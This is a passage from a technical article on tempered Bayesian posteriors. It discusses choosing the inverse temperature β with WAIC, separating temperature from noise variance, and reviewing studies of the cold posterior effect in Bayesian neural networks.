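where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the quantile function of the standard normal distribution. The multiple of σ is 0.67 for two candidates, 1.96 for twenty and 2.58 for a hundred. In their simulated regressions with 100 observations, the bias was negligible with two candidates and grew as they added more.

The formula overstates the problem for a grid of temperatures, because neighbouring values of β give nearly the same WAIC. A grid ten times finer has ten times as many candidates but adds hardly any new noise. A wider grid adds more noise, because the noise in WAIC is less correlated between distant temperatures.

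McLatchie and Vehtari distinguish this optimism from over-fitting in selection, where the chosen candidate is worse than another. Their regressions showed strong optimism and almost no over-fitting, but temperature selection can produce both. In the three-dimensional model with $|h|^2=6$, choosing between the warm and cold limits by WAIC raises the average error to $1.86/n$, while WAIC's estimate of the chosen limit's error averages only $1.02/n$.

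They also advise extra care when the total log scores of two models differ by less than about 4. This difference is $n$ times the difference in average loss. The temperature effects in the three-dimensional model and the tanh network are well below 4. Differences above 4 require a model in which λ and ν are far apart.

### Practical safeguards

The most useful precaution is to limit the range of β in advance. In the normal-mean example, the large losses come from values of β near $n^{-1/2}$. If β is restricted to between 1/4 and 4, every choice has an average error within about $2/n^2$ of $1/(2n)$, so the error added by tuning quickly becomes negligible as $n$ grows. An upper limit also prevents the infinite loss in the coin example. Extending the grid can show whether WAIC has a minimum, but a WAIC curve that keeps falling slowly is a poor reason to adopt an extreme temperature. For prior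 hyperparameters with no finite optimum, Watanabe recommends adding a regularisation term, and a penalty on $|\log\beta|$ would do the same for temperature.

Within the range, β = 1 is a sensible default unless the paired difference in WAIC is several times its standard error. McLatchie and Vehtari warn that the usual standard error can be too small when two models are very similar, as they are at neighbouring temperatures. Plotting WAIC against β also helps, because it can reveal two separate minima of similar depth, which mean that the data do not determine β.

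WAIC should also agree with cross-validation at the selected temperature. *Understanding the Trade-offs in Accuracy and Uncertainty Quantification* (2025), on Bayesian neural networks, recommends checking WAIC against a form of importance-sampling cross-validation that smooths the largest weights, because WAIC is less robust when the sample is small and the prior is weak. Agreement rules out some numerical problems, but not the noise that affects both criteria.

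Simulation can reduce that noise in some models. Watanabe (2015) suggests drawing new datasets from the fitted predictive density and averaging the WAIC differences over them. In the normal example, approximating this average with a formula reduced the standard deviation of the chosen hyperparameter from 0.19 to 0.006. The method requires a correct model and is justified only for regular ones. In a singular model, the fitted density usually lies slightly away from the singularity, so the simulated datasets may lead to a different temperature than the real data would.

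Fresh data avoid the problem in principle, because the loss on new observations estimates the generalisation loss of the posterior already fitted. But the differences in loss between temperatures are so small that detecting them takes a large test set. For the normal mean at $n=20$, the average difference between β = 1 and β = 10 reaches two standard errors only with about 15,000 new observations, which would be better used to fit the model.

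A user who tunes β should not report the minimum WAIC as the expected loss, because nested cross-validation gives a fairer estimate. It holds out each part of the data in turn, repeats the entire search for β on the rest, and scores the resulting prediction on the held-out part. Since the held-out points are not used in the search, the estimate includes any loss added by choosing β from the data.

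## Temperature compared with noise variance

Changing β from one fixed value to another usually changes the Bayes generalisation loss by at most order 1/n. In regression, β can also describe the noise, and it can then matter far more. Watanabe remarks in the 2010 paper on cross-validation that β "can be understood as the variance of the unknown additional noise", and so may be optimised, though β strictly corresponds to the reciprocal of that variance.

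Suppose a regression model gives the output $y$ a normal density centred at $f(x,w)$ with a fixed variance σ². Raising this density to the power β gives

$$\mathcal N\big(y\mid f(x,w),\sigma^2\big)^{\beta}=c(\beta)\,\mathcal N\big(y\mid f(x,w),\sigma^2/\beta\big),$$

where $c(\beta)$ does not depend on $w$ and so cancels when the posterior is rescaled. The tempered posterior is therefore the ordinary posterior of a model with noise variance σ²/β. With σ² = 1, for example, β = 0.25 gives the same posterior as ordinary Bayes with a noise variance of 4.

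The two readings of β lead to different predictions. When β is treated as a temperature, Bayes prediction averages normal densities with the original variance σ², whereas treating β as a noise parameter would mean averaging densities with variance σ²/β. Watanabe's WAIC scores the first kind of prediction, so minimising it tunes β as a temperature rather than as part of the noise variance.

### A normal model with the wrong variance

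The smallest example is a normal model with unknown mean, a variance fixed at 1 and a flat prior, fitted to normal data whose variance is really $s^2$. With the predictive variance left at its original value, Watanabe's formula for regular misspecified models gives, for $n$ times the excess loss over the best density in the model,

$$\frac{1+s^2(\beta-1)}{2\beta}.$$

| Data variance $s^2$ | β = 0.25 | β = 1 | β → ∞ |
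|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −4 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 1.625 | 0.5 | 0.125 |

As in the Poisson example, the entry is negative because averaging over the posterior adds some of the missing variance. Here it raises the predictive variance from 1 to $1+1/(\beta n)$, which is closer to 4.

Now let the predictive variance change as well. The predictive density has variance $(1+1/n)/\beta$, and its expected loss differs from the loss at β = 1 by exactly

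$$\tfrac12\big(\beta s^2-\log\beta\big)-\tfrac12s^2 .$$

This is lowest at $\beta=1/s^2$, where the model's noise variance equals the true one. At any sample size, the gain over $\beta=1$ is $\tfrac12(s^2-1-\log s^2)$, which is 0.81 for $s^2=4$ and 0.32 for $s^2=0.25$. For $s^2=4$, using $\beta=0.25$ with the original predictive variance gains only 0.043 at $n=100$ and 0.00045 at $n=10{,}000$.

If the data are more spread out than the model, changing the temperature alone can recover the larger gain, but only by making the posterior far too wide. For $s^2=4$ and $n=100$, the best β is about 0.003, which gives the posterior a standard deviation of about 1.7, although the sample determines the mean to within about 0.2. If the data are less spread out than the model, no temperature helps much, because averaging over the posterior can only widen the predictive density.

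### Choosing a noise variance with WAIC

*A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (2020) points out that multiplying the loss by β does not change the best parameter $w_0$. Knowing $w_0$ therefore gives no information about β. A noise variance, by contrast, is a property of the data, and we can estimate it more precisely with more observations.

To use WAIC for this purpose, replace each density by its renormalised power,

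$$p(y\mid x,w,\beta)=\frac{p(y\mid x,w)^\beta}{\int p(y'\mid x,w)^\beta\,dy'},$$

which Ng and colleagues call the tempered model. For normal noise, the tempered posterior is the ordinary posterior of this model, so WAIC takes its β = 1 form. The correction is the functional variance of the new log densities, divided by $n$. Since these are β times the old ones plus a constant, the correction equals $\beta^2V/n$ in terms of the original $V$, instead of $\beta V/n$.

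In the normal example, minimising this version of WAIC gives

$$\frac1\beta=S^2\Big(\frac{n}{n+1}+\frac2n\Big),$$

where $S^2$ is the average squared distance of the observations from their mean. At $n=20$ the selected variance averages almost exactly $s^2$, with a standard deviation of 32% of $s^2$. At $n=2000$ the standard deviation is 3%. Under a correct model, WAIC for a pure temperature selected β = ∞ in about half of datasets even at $n=2000$.

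If the assumed noise variance was already right, tuning it adds about $1/(2n)$ to the expected loss, as one extra parameter in a regular model would. This is twice the increase from tuning a pure temperature in the same example. But at $n=100$, tuning the variance lowers the expected loss overall once the assumed variance is wrong by more than about 14%.

The kind of posterior predictive check applied to the ancient Greek words can fail to identify a pure temperature. *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?* (2026) shows that in the Gaussian linear model, the check's p-value cannot be used to distinguish one learning rate from another at any sample size.

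### Temperature after the noise is right

Getting the noise variance right does not always give the best regression curve. *A Limit Theorem in Singular Regression Problem*, the paper Watanabe cites for the remark about noise, separates the two quantities. It multiplies half the squared error by β in the posterior, and gives the true noise its own variance σ². If the model contains the true regression function, $n$ times the excess of half the squared prediction error tends to

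$$\frac{\lambda-\nu}{\beta}+\nu\sigma^2 .$$

At β = 1/σ², which is ordinary Bayes with the correct noise variance, ν cancels and the value is λσ². In a regular model the value is $d\sigma^2/2$ at every β. In a singular model another β may do better, as with log loss, but the effect of changing β is still of order $1/n$.

The paper also gives an estimate for choosing β when only the curve matters. It multiplies the training squared error by $1+2\beta V/(nN)$, where $N$ is the number of outputs and $V$ here means the posterior variance of the fitted outputs, summed over the training points. The estimate does not require knowing σ², because the training error supplies the scale of the noise.

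A user who cares about the whole predictive density can therefore choose the noise variance and the temperature separately. The noise variance comes first, because a wrong value raises the generalisation error by an amount that does not shrink with $n$. Adjusting the posterior's temperature afterwards, with the predictive variance held fixed, brings only small gains, and the choice of temperature is unreliable.

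### Marginal likelihood

Maximising the marginal likelihood is another way to choose a noise variance, but maximising $Z_n(\beta)$ is not a valid way to choose β. For discrete data, $Z_n(\beta)$ is always largest at β = 0, and for continuous data, the β that maximises it depends on the units of measurement.

For a correct normal model with standard deviation 1, the log density never exceeds −0.92, so $Z_n(\beta)$ falls as β rises and is largest at β = 0. If the same data are recorded in units ten times as large, the standard deviation becomes 0.1, the log density averages about 0.88 across observations, and $Z_n(\beta)$ eventually grows without limit as β rises. The change of units therefore moves the β that maximises $Z_n(\beta)$ from zero to infinity, although the posterior at each β still describes the same beliefs about the same data.

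The tempered model does not have this problem because its densities integrate to one at every β. If the prior does not depend on the data, the marginal likelihood is a probability density over datasets, and a change of units multiplies it by the same factor at every β. In the normal example, maximising the marginal likelihood over β gives $1/\beta=nS^2/(n-1)$, the usual unbiased estimate of the variance.

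Tokuda, Nagata and Okada (2016), in *Simultaneous Estimation of Noise Variance and Number of Peaks*, applied this method to a singular model, a spectrum of overlapping peaks. They write $b$ for the reciprocal of the noise variance and call it a "quasi-inverse temperature". Their marginal likelihood contains the factor $(b/2\pi)^{n/2}$, and they point out that it would not be a probability density without this factor. At the value of $b$ that maximises the marginal likelihood, the posterior average of the mean squared residual equals $1/b$.

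They tested the method on 301 simulated points from three peaks with $b=100$, and it selected three peaks and $b=102.9$. Fixing $b$ at small values tended to give too few peaks, while large values tended to give too many because the model then treated noise as signal. *Emergent limits of an indirect measurement from phase transitions of inference* (Tokuda, Nagata and Okada, 2020) also shows that the selected $b$ converges to the true value as the sample grows, if the number of peaks is right.

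For classification, the link between tempering and a noise parameter is weaker. If a classifier has class probabilities $f_k$, the tempered model has class probabilities proportional to $f_k^\beta$. At β = 3, probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 become 0.974, 0.023 and 0.003. As in the coin example, the normalising sum depends on $w$, so the tempered posterior is the tempered model's posterior only under a prior that depends on the training inputs. With the original prior, the tempered model has a valid marginal likelihood, but its posterior differs from the tempered posterior.

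### A joint fit of β and the weights

Ng and colleagues want a β for neural networks that gives a low log loss. They quote Watanabe's error formula but reject estimating λ and ν, because this requires posterior samples at many temperatures and takes at least as much computation as a grid search. Minimising WAIC also requires these samples, although it doesn't need held-out data.

They also considered the marginal likelihood but judged it intractable in general for these models. The usual Laplace approximation treats the posterior as normal around its peak, which is unreliable for singular models.

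Instead, they fit β and the weights together by maximum likelihood in the tempered model. They start at β = 1 and take gradient steps in log β to keep β positive. They select the β and weights with the highest likelihood on a validation set, discard the weights, and sample from the tempered posterior at that β.

In the normal example, maximum likelihood gives $1/\beta=S^2$, which is slightly too small on average. In a linear regression with $d$ coefficients and noise variance $s^2$, the corresponding estimate averages $s^2(1-d/n)$. If a network can fit its training data exactly, the estimate goes to zero and $\beta$ goes to infinity. One of the networks in the experiments has 641 weights and only 614 training points, so it is essential to use a validation set to decide when to stop training.

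The supporting theory covers linear regression with normal noise. Ng and colleagues derive a lower bound on the expected log predictive density and show that maximising it means matching σ²/β to the squared prediction error on new data. The bound applies when predictions use the changed variance and the prior is tempered too, which keeps the centre of the posterior fixed as β varies.

### Results on six benchmarks

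The experiments used small networks on three regression datasets (Concrete, Energy and Naval) and convolutional networks on two image datasets (MNIST and CIFAR10). CIFAR10 was used both with and without data augmentation, which trains on randomly flipped and shifted copies of the images. The comparison was a grid search over nine values of β from 0.1 to 1000, and each experiment was repeated five times.

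The regression results show the two kinds of prediction side by side. The table gives the average log loss on test data.

| Dataset | Predictive variance | β = 1 | Jointly fitted β | β from grid search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | original | 0.51 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| Concrete | changed | 0.51 | 0.13 | −0.02 |
| Energy | original | −1.22 | −1.29 | −1.31 |
| Energy | changed | −1.22 | −1.78 | −1.85 |
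| Naval | original | −1.38 | −1.38 | −1.38 |
| Naval | changed | −1.38 | −3.16 | −3.71 |

On Naval, changing the predictive variance lowered the loss by 1.8, while changing only the temperature lowered it by 0.006. The paper gives the fixed noise variance as 0.1, but losses near −1.38 are possible only if 0.1 is the standard deviation and the variance is 0.01. Dividing 0.01 by the test squared error gives 0.12 for Concrete and 6 for Energy, close to the β values the joint fit selected. The low β for Concrete and the high β for Energy therefore mostly corrected a badly set noise level.

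Point predictions are the same under either predictive variance. The next table compares them with the predictions of a single network trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD).

| | SGD | β = 1 | Jointly fitted β | β from grid search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete, squared error × 1000 | 106 | 75 | 82 | 76 |
| Energy, squared error × 1000 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| Naval, squared error × 1000 | 0.149 | 0.045 | 0.032 | 0.027 |
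| MNIST, accuracy | 99.05% | 99.28% | 99.38% | 99.32% |
| CIFAR10, accuracy | 84.9% | 89.1% | 89.9% | 89.9% |
| CIFAR10 augmented, accuracy | 91.9% | 88.4% | 92.8% | 92.8% |

The joint fit comes close to the grid search throughout. On Concrete, β = 1 has the lowest error, but the standard errors of 4 to 8 are as large as the differences between the three Bayesian columns.

On CIFAR10, treating β as a noise parameter did not work. With augmentation, the fitted β lowered the log loss from 0.34 to 0.23 when Ng and colleagues averaged the original class probabilities, but raised it to 0.81 when they averaged the tempered ones. Without augmentation, the loss fell from 0.33 to 0.32 with the original probabilities and rose to 0.72 with the tempered ones.

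One reason may be that the likelihood alone cannot determine β in these classifiers. Doubling β has the same effect on the tempered probabilities as doubling the weights and biases of the last layer. The value of β must then depend on the starting point, the weight penalty and the stopping rule. Across the five CIFAR10 runs without augmentation, the selected β was near 3.5 three times and near 21 twice, but this difference had little effect on the loss of the original probabilities.

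On the augmented images, fitting the weights and β together gave β ≈ 13. Temperature scaling, an older method, trains the weights first and then fits β on validation data. It gave β ≈ 1.6, with an accuracy of 90.5% and a log loss of 0.29.

Ng and colleagues report a 4-fold speed-up over grid search for the small regression networks and an 8-fold speed-up for the image classifiers. On CIFAR10 without augmentation, the joint fit took 28 minutes and the whole procedure just under five hours, compared with 39 hours for the grid. The procedure is faster because it samples at one temperature instead of nine, so the speed-up would be smaller against a coarser grid.

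The grid search is also an imperfect benchmark, because the sampler did not reliably reach low temperatures. On Naval, with the target set to β = 1000, a diagnostic based on the sampler's momentum indicated that the actual β was between about 200 and 430. The authors list further limits of their method: poor optimisation can give a poor β, they tested only normal priors, and they have no guarantee for neural networks in general.

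## Measured temperature effects in Bayesian neural networks

A Bayesian neural network has a posterior distribution over its weights instead of a single trained set of weights. Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020) reported in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* that such networks often predict better at β above 1 than at β = 1. This result, called the cold posterior effect, is why Ng and colleagues wanted a quick way to choose β.

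### The 2020 experiments

Wenzel and colleagues trained ResNet-20, a convolutional image classifier, on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. They also trained a CNN-LSTM, which combines convolutional and recurrent layers, to classify IMDB film reviews as positive or negative. Every weight had a standard normal prior, and β applied to both the prior and the likelihood. They sampled the weights with a form of stochastic-gradient MCMC, which adds noise to gradient steps computed from small batches of data. The sampler made 1,500 passes through the images and kept 27 sets of weights, and it made 500 passes through the reviews and kept seven.

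On both CIFAR-10 and IMDB, Wenzel and colleagues found that the posterior at β = 1 predicted worse than a single network trained by SGD. On CIFAR-10, log loss and accuracy improved markedly once β exceeded 10, and the posterior still beat SGD at β = 10,000. On IMDB, the best values of β were between about 5 and 100. Wenzel and colleagues also found that many earlier papers had used β above 1, in one case because of a programming mistake.

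The effect appeared at every batch size and prior variance they tried, and it was stronger in deeper and wider networks. To check the sampler, they simulated data from the prior of very small networks, so that β = 1 had to be best on average. Both their sampler and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), a slower and more accurate method, did best at β = 1.

### Long HMC runs and data augmentation

In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) then ran HMC on full-sized networks, using the whole training set at every step. Their CIFAR-10 run kept 720 samples and took as much computation as 60 million epochs of ordinary training. At β = 1, HMC had better accuracy and log loss than both SGD and an ensemble of 50 separately trained networks on CIFAR-10 and IMDB.

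Their main temperature sweep with HMC used IMDB, with one chain of 40 samples at each of six values of β from 0.1 to 33. Log loss and accuracy were best at β = 1. For CIFAR-10, they reran the 2020 code at two temperatures, with and without data augmentation.

| Normalisation | Augmentation | Accuracy, β = 1 | Accuracy, β = 10 | Log loss, β = 1 | Log loss, β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch | yes | 87.5% | 91.1% | 0.376 | 0.282 |
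| Filter response | yes | 85.5% | 89.6% | 0.434 | 0.317 |
| Batch | no | 86.9% | 85.2% | 0.401 | 0.479 |
| Filter response | no | 84.3% | 80.8% | 0.471 | 0.574 |

Cooling helped when the training data were augmented and hurt when they were not, whichever normalisation the network used. Only two temperatures were tested, so the results don't show whether some β between 1 and 10 would have been better still.

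Izmailov and colleagues suggest that cooling is reasonable with augmentation because the network sees more data than the likelihood counts. But augmentation cannot be the whole explanation. The IMDB experiment did not use it, although Izmailov and colleagues got 85.5% accuracy there at β = 1 by running the 2020 code with its default settings, compared with the published 81%. The two groups disagree about a CIFAR-10 experiment from 2020 without augmentation or batch normalisation. Wenzel and colleagues called it slightly inconclusive but thought the effect remained, while Izmailov and colleagues consider its results at β = 1 near-optimal. Nabarro and co-authors (2022) later built augmentation into a valid likelihood and still found a cold posterior effect.

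### Approximate posteriors

The newest temperature sweep is by Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin (2026), in *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks*. They compared seven approximate methods on three image datasets without augmentation, at values of β from 1 to 10 million. The strength of the effect depended mainly on the method:

- Mean-field variational inference, which approximates the posterior by an independent normal distribution for each weight, showed a pronounced effect. It also performed worst, even at its best temperatures.
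- The Laplace approximation gave mixed results.
- Particle methods, which train several networks together and push them apart, performed best and depended only weakly on β.

The sweep included no MCMC and no β below 1, so it could not reveal a preference for warmer posteriors.

Odgers, Riegler and colleagues (2026), in *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance*, explain why the mean-field approximation favours cooling. They prove that in linear regression with a correct model and prior, the approximation overestimates predictive variance, on average, at inputs like those in the training data. Suppose a regression has $P$ features that always equal one another, input vectors of length 1, noise variance 1, standard normal priors and 100 observations. At such an input vector, the exact posterior variance of the regression function is 0.01. The mean-field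 variance is 0.02 for $P=2$ and 0.91 for $P=1024$, close to the prior variance of 1. Tempering both prior and likelihood divides the variance by β and leaves the mean unchanged, so the approximation matches the exact posterior at β ≈ 2 for $P=2$ and β ≈ 92 for $P=1024$.

Their evidence for networks is preliminary. Of two networks fitted to the same data, the wider network had much wider uncertainty intervals. Poor approximation can therefore cause a cold posterior effect, but the effect can also occur with exact posteriors. Yijie Zhang's thesis, *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks*, shows this in misspecified linear regressions.

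### Label noise

Another explanation is that standard classifiers assume too many labels are wrong or ambiguous. Kapoor and co-authors give an example with 100 classes in *On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification* (2022). Under a uniform prior over the class probabilities, seeing one label raises the probability of that class from 1% to only about 2%. With the likelihood raised to the power 100, it would rise to about 50%. They propose either tempering or a likelihood with an explicit parameter for label noise. According to *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023), correctly modelling label noise reduces the cold posterior effect but does not remove it.

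Adlam, Snoek and Smith (2020), in *Cold Posteriors and Aleatoric Uncertainty*, reproduced the effect on CIFAR-10 with a Gaussian process, the limit of an infinitely wide network. They also simulated a regression with a noise standard deviation of 0.1. The best β was 1 when the model assumed this value, above 1 when it assumed a standard deviation of 1, and below 1 when it assumed 0.01. In this regression β also rescaled the predictive noise, so the experiment shows the benefit of correcting the noise variance but does not show that changing the temperature alone would help as much.

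Aitchison (2020), in *A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks*, attributes the low noise to the way researchers curate benchmark datasets. Suppose an image enters the dataset only if $S$ labellers independently choose the same class $y$. The probability of that agreement is

$$p(y\mid x,w)^S,$$

which is the ordinary likelihood raised to the power $S$. In simulations that left out the rejected images, the best β was close to $S$ but not exactly equal to it.

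Aitchison tested the curation explanation on galaxy photographs that each had about 50 labels. On the images with the most agreement, cooling reduced log loss and error by a factor of about three. On randomly chosen images, the reduction was only about 20%. Adding label noise to CIFAR-10 removed the benefit of cooling and eventually reversed it. The benefit also nearly vanished when Aitchison trained on about 50 human labels per image instead of one. This result is weaker evidence for curation, because 50 labels give each image up to 50 times the usual weight in the likelihood, much as a higher β does.

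There is also evidence against curation as a general cause of the cold posterior effect. In *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior*, Noci, Roth and colleagues found no such effect on a real curated dataset, although they could produce one by curating data artificially.

### The prior

Wenzel and colleagues suspected that the standard normal prior caused the cold posterior effect. They found that a typical draw of ResNet-20's weights from this prior assigned most images to the same few classes. Changing the prior's variance did not remove the effect, but Fortuin and co-authors later used stochastic-gradient MCMC with heavy-tailed priors and reduced it.

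The choice of prior mattered less in other experiments. Cheng and colleagues compared normal, Laplace, Cauchy and Student-t priors and found largely overlapping temperature curves within each method. In the HMC runs on IMDB, accuracy at β = 1 was 86.6% with a normal prior, 86.9% with a heavier-tailed logistic prior and 86.3% with a mixture of normals. All these priors treat the weights as independent, so the comparisons provide little evidence about priors designed for a particular architecture.

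### Underfitting and the condition for β = 1

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *The Cold Posterior Effect Indicates Underfitting*, argue that a wrong likelihood or prior produces the cold posterior effect only if it makes the posterior underfit. They also give a condition for β = 1 to be optimal. It uses a distribution $\bar p$, obtained by updating the posterior with one new observation from the true source and averaging the result over all the observations that might arrive. The slope of the Bayes generalisation loss at β = 1 is zero exactly when $\bar p$ and the original posterior have the same Gibbs loss on the original training data.

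The proof starts from the effect of β on the predictive density of a new observation $X$:

$$\frac{d}{d\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_w[p(X\mid w)]=-n\,\mathrm{Cov}_w\big(p(X\mid w),L_n(w)\big).$$

Dividing by $\mathbb{E}_w[p(X\mid w)]$ turns the covariance into the change in the average of $L_n$ when the posterior is updated with $X$. Averaging over $X$ then gives

$$\frac{d}{d\beta}\,(\text{Bayes generalisation loss})=n\,\big(\mathbb{E}_{\bar p}[L_n(w)]-\mathbb{E}_w[L_n(w)]\big).$$

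A slightly colder posterior therefore predicts better if one more observation would, on average, improve the fit to the data already in hand.

For the normal mean with a flat prior, a new observation narrows the posterior, which lowers the training loss, and moves its centre away from the original sample mean, which raises the loss. At β = 1 these effects cancel exactly when averaged over datasets. On a single dataset, slight cooling lowers the generalisation error if the sample mean is within one standard error of the true mean, and raises it if the sample mean is further away.

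A zero slope at β = 1 does not prove that this value is best, since the loss could have a maximum or only a local minimum there. The link to underfitting follows partly from the definition. Zhang and colleagues call a posterior underfit if another posterior has lower training and test losses, and raising β always lowers the Gibbs training loss. If cooling also lowers the test loss, the original posterior therefore counts as underfit, whatever the cause.

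Zhang and colleagues find that larger networks fit the data more easily and so show a weaker temperature effect. This conflicts with the 2020 experiments, where the best β was higher for larger networks. Wenzel and colleagues suspected that an unsuitable prior has more influence in larger networks.

### Log loss, accuracy and calibration

The best β also depends on the performance measure. Accuracy depends only on which class gets the highest probability, while log loss penalises confident mistakes heavily. Calibration error compares predicted confidence with actual accuracy, so a well-calibrated classifier can still have low accuracy.

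*The Fine Print on Tempered Posteriors* (Pitas and Arbel, 2024) examined this trade-off under the Laplace approximation. The coldest posterior often had the best accuracy, and any improvement in calibration from a warmer one came with lower accuracy. The table compares these findings with those of the other studies.

| Study | Posterior | Log loss | Accuracy | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wenzel and colleagues, CIFAR-10 with augmentation | Stochastic-gradient samples | Best above β = 10 | Best above β = 10 | Better when cold |
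| Izmailov and colleagues, IMDB | HMC | Best at β = 1 | Best at β = 1 | Slightly better when cold |
| Cheng and colleagues | Mean-field | Better when cold | Better when cold | Better when cold |
| Pitas and Arbel | Laplace | – | Coldest often best | Gains reduce accuracy |

The effect of β also depends on the test data. Izmailov and colleagues trained a small network on clean handwritten digits and tested it on digits with added noise. At one noise level, a single HMC draw at β = 1 was about 20% accurate, while SGD was nearly 60% accurate. At β = 1000, HMC was about as robust as SGD. Odgers and colleagues found that β often needed to be below 1 for inputs unlike the training data, but they were adjusting a mean-field approximation to match the exact posterior.

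*Priors Matter* (2025) compared five temperatures in reinforcement learning on MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games, and found that agents with colder posteriors scored higher.

### Comparison with the large-sample theory

Watanabe's formulas assume an exact posterior, a fixed prior and enough data that the predictions have nearly settled. These experiments break all three assumptions to some degree.

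The IMDB network has far more weights than training reviews, and HMC showed that most weights had about the same spread in the posterior as in the prior. The predictions also varied between draws, so this spread was not just harmless redundancy in the weights. On some held-out CIFAR-10 images, the probability of the true class was near 1 in some draws and near 0 in others. The formula for the Bayes error uses a second-order expansion that is accurate only if the log density varies little between draws.

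Most of the sweeps also temper the prior. At β = 100, this turns a standard normal prior into one with a standard deviation of 0.1, so the sweep tests a tighter prior as well as a colder likelihood.

The differences in loss are also very large for the theory. In a ResNet-20 with filter response normalisation, trained without augmentation, raising β from 1 to 10 increased the log loss by 0.10. If the formula applied at $n=50{,}000$, ν(10) would have to exceed λ by about 5,700 to account for this increase, whereas λ itself was about 5.6 in Watanabe's small tanh network.

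No published study appears to have measured ν(1) − λ in a large network, so the slope rule remains untested there. No study appears to have used WAIC to compare temperatures in a large network either. The closest results are Watanabe's estimates for the tanh network and Plummer's measurements across β in a network with ten hidden units.

*Measuring Dead Directions* (2026) provides indirect evidence from trained vision transformers. It studies directions in which the loss is unusually flat, like the parameter of the cubic model. In a toy regression, such a direction contributed less to ν when its effect on the output overlapped with that of ordinary parameters. The overlap in the transformers was between 0.62 and 0.81, which is high enough to imply a reduction in ν, but the paper measured the reduction only in the toy regression.

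### WAIC from stochastic-gradient samples

Computing WAIC for a network requires, for each training point, a log density that does not depend on the other points. Batch normalisation violates this requirement, and random augmentation makes the log density random, so the network could use neither. To temper only the likelihood, the sampler would multiply the likelihood part of the gradient by β and leave the prior part and the added noise as they are at β = 1.

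The program must then compute the log density of every training point for each draw it keeps. This adds little computation, since 27 draws need 27 passes through the data, compared with 1,500 for the sampling. Getting enough draws is harder. With seven independent draws and normally distributed log densities, the estimated variance at each point has a standard error of 58%. All the points share the same draws, so averaging over points removes only part of this error.

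The sampler must also reach the intended temperature. Finite step sizes and batch noise tend to widen the sampled distribution, which inflates the functional variance $V$. Ng and colleagues' sampler reached a β of only about 200 to 430 on Naval, where the target was 1000. In a regular model, multiplying the measured $V$ by the target β would then make WAIC's correction 2.3 to 5 times too large. Using the measured β may not fully fix this error, because batch noise is stronger in some directions than in others. A practical check is to reduce the step size and enlarge the batches until the WAIC differences stop changing.

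*An Asymptotic Equation Linking WAIC and WBIC in Singular Models* suggests a stochastic-gradient sampler for computing WBIC in networks, but describes its implementation and convergence as open problems. The HMC results are more encouraging for WAIC because it depends on the weights only through the predictions. Separate chains agreed closely on 91% of the predicted probabilities for CIFAR-10 and 98% for IMDB, even though some weights differed greatly between chains.

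On large benchmarks, held-out data are a simpler way to choose β than WAIC. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, and a validation set of that size would clearly show a difference in log loss of 0.1. WAIC would be more useful when data are too scarce to hold any out, but its large-sample approximation is least reliable then.
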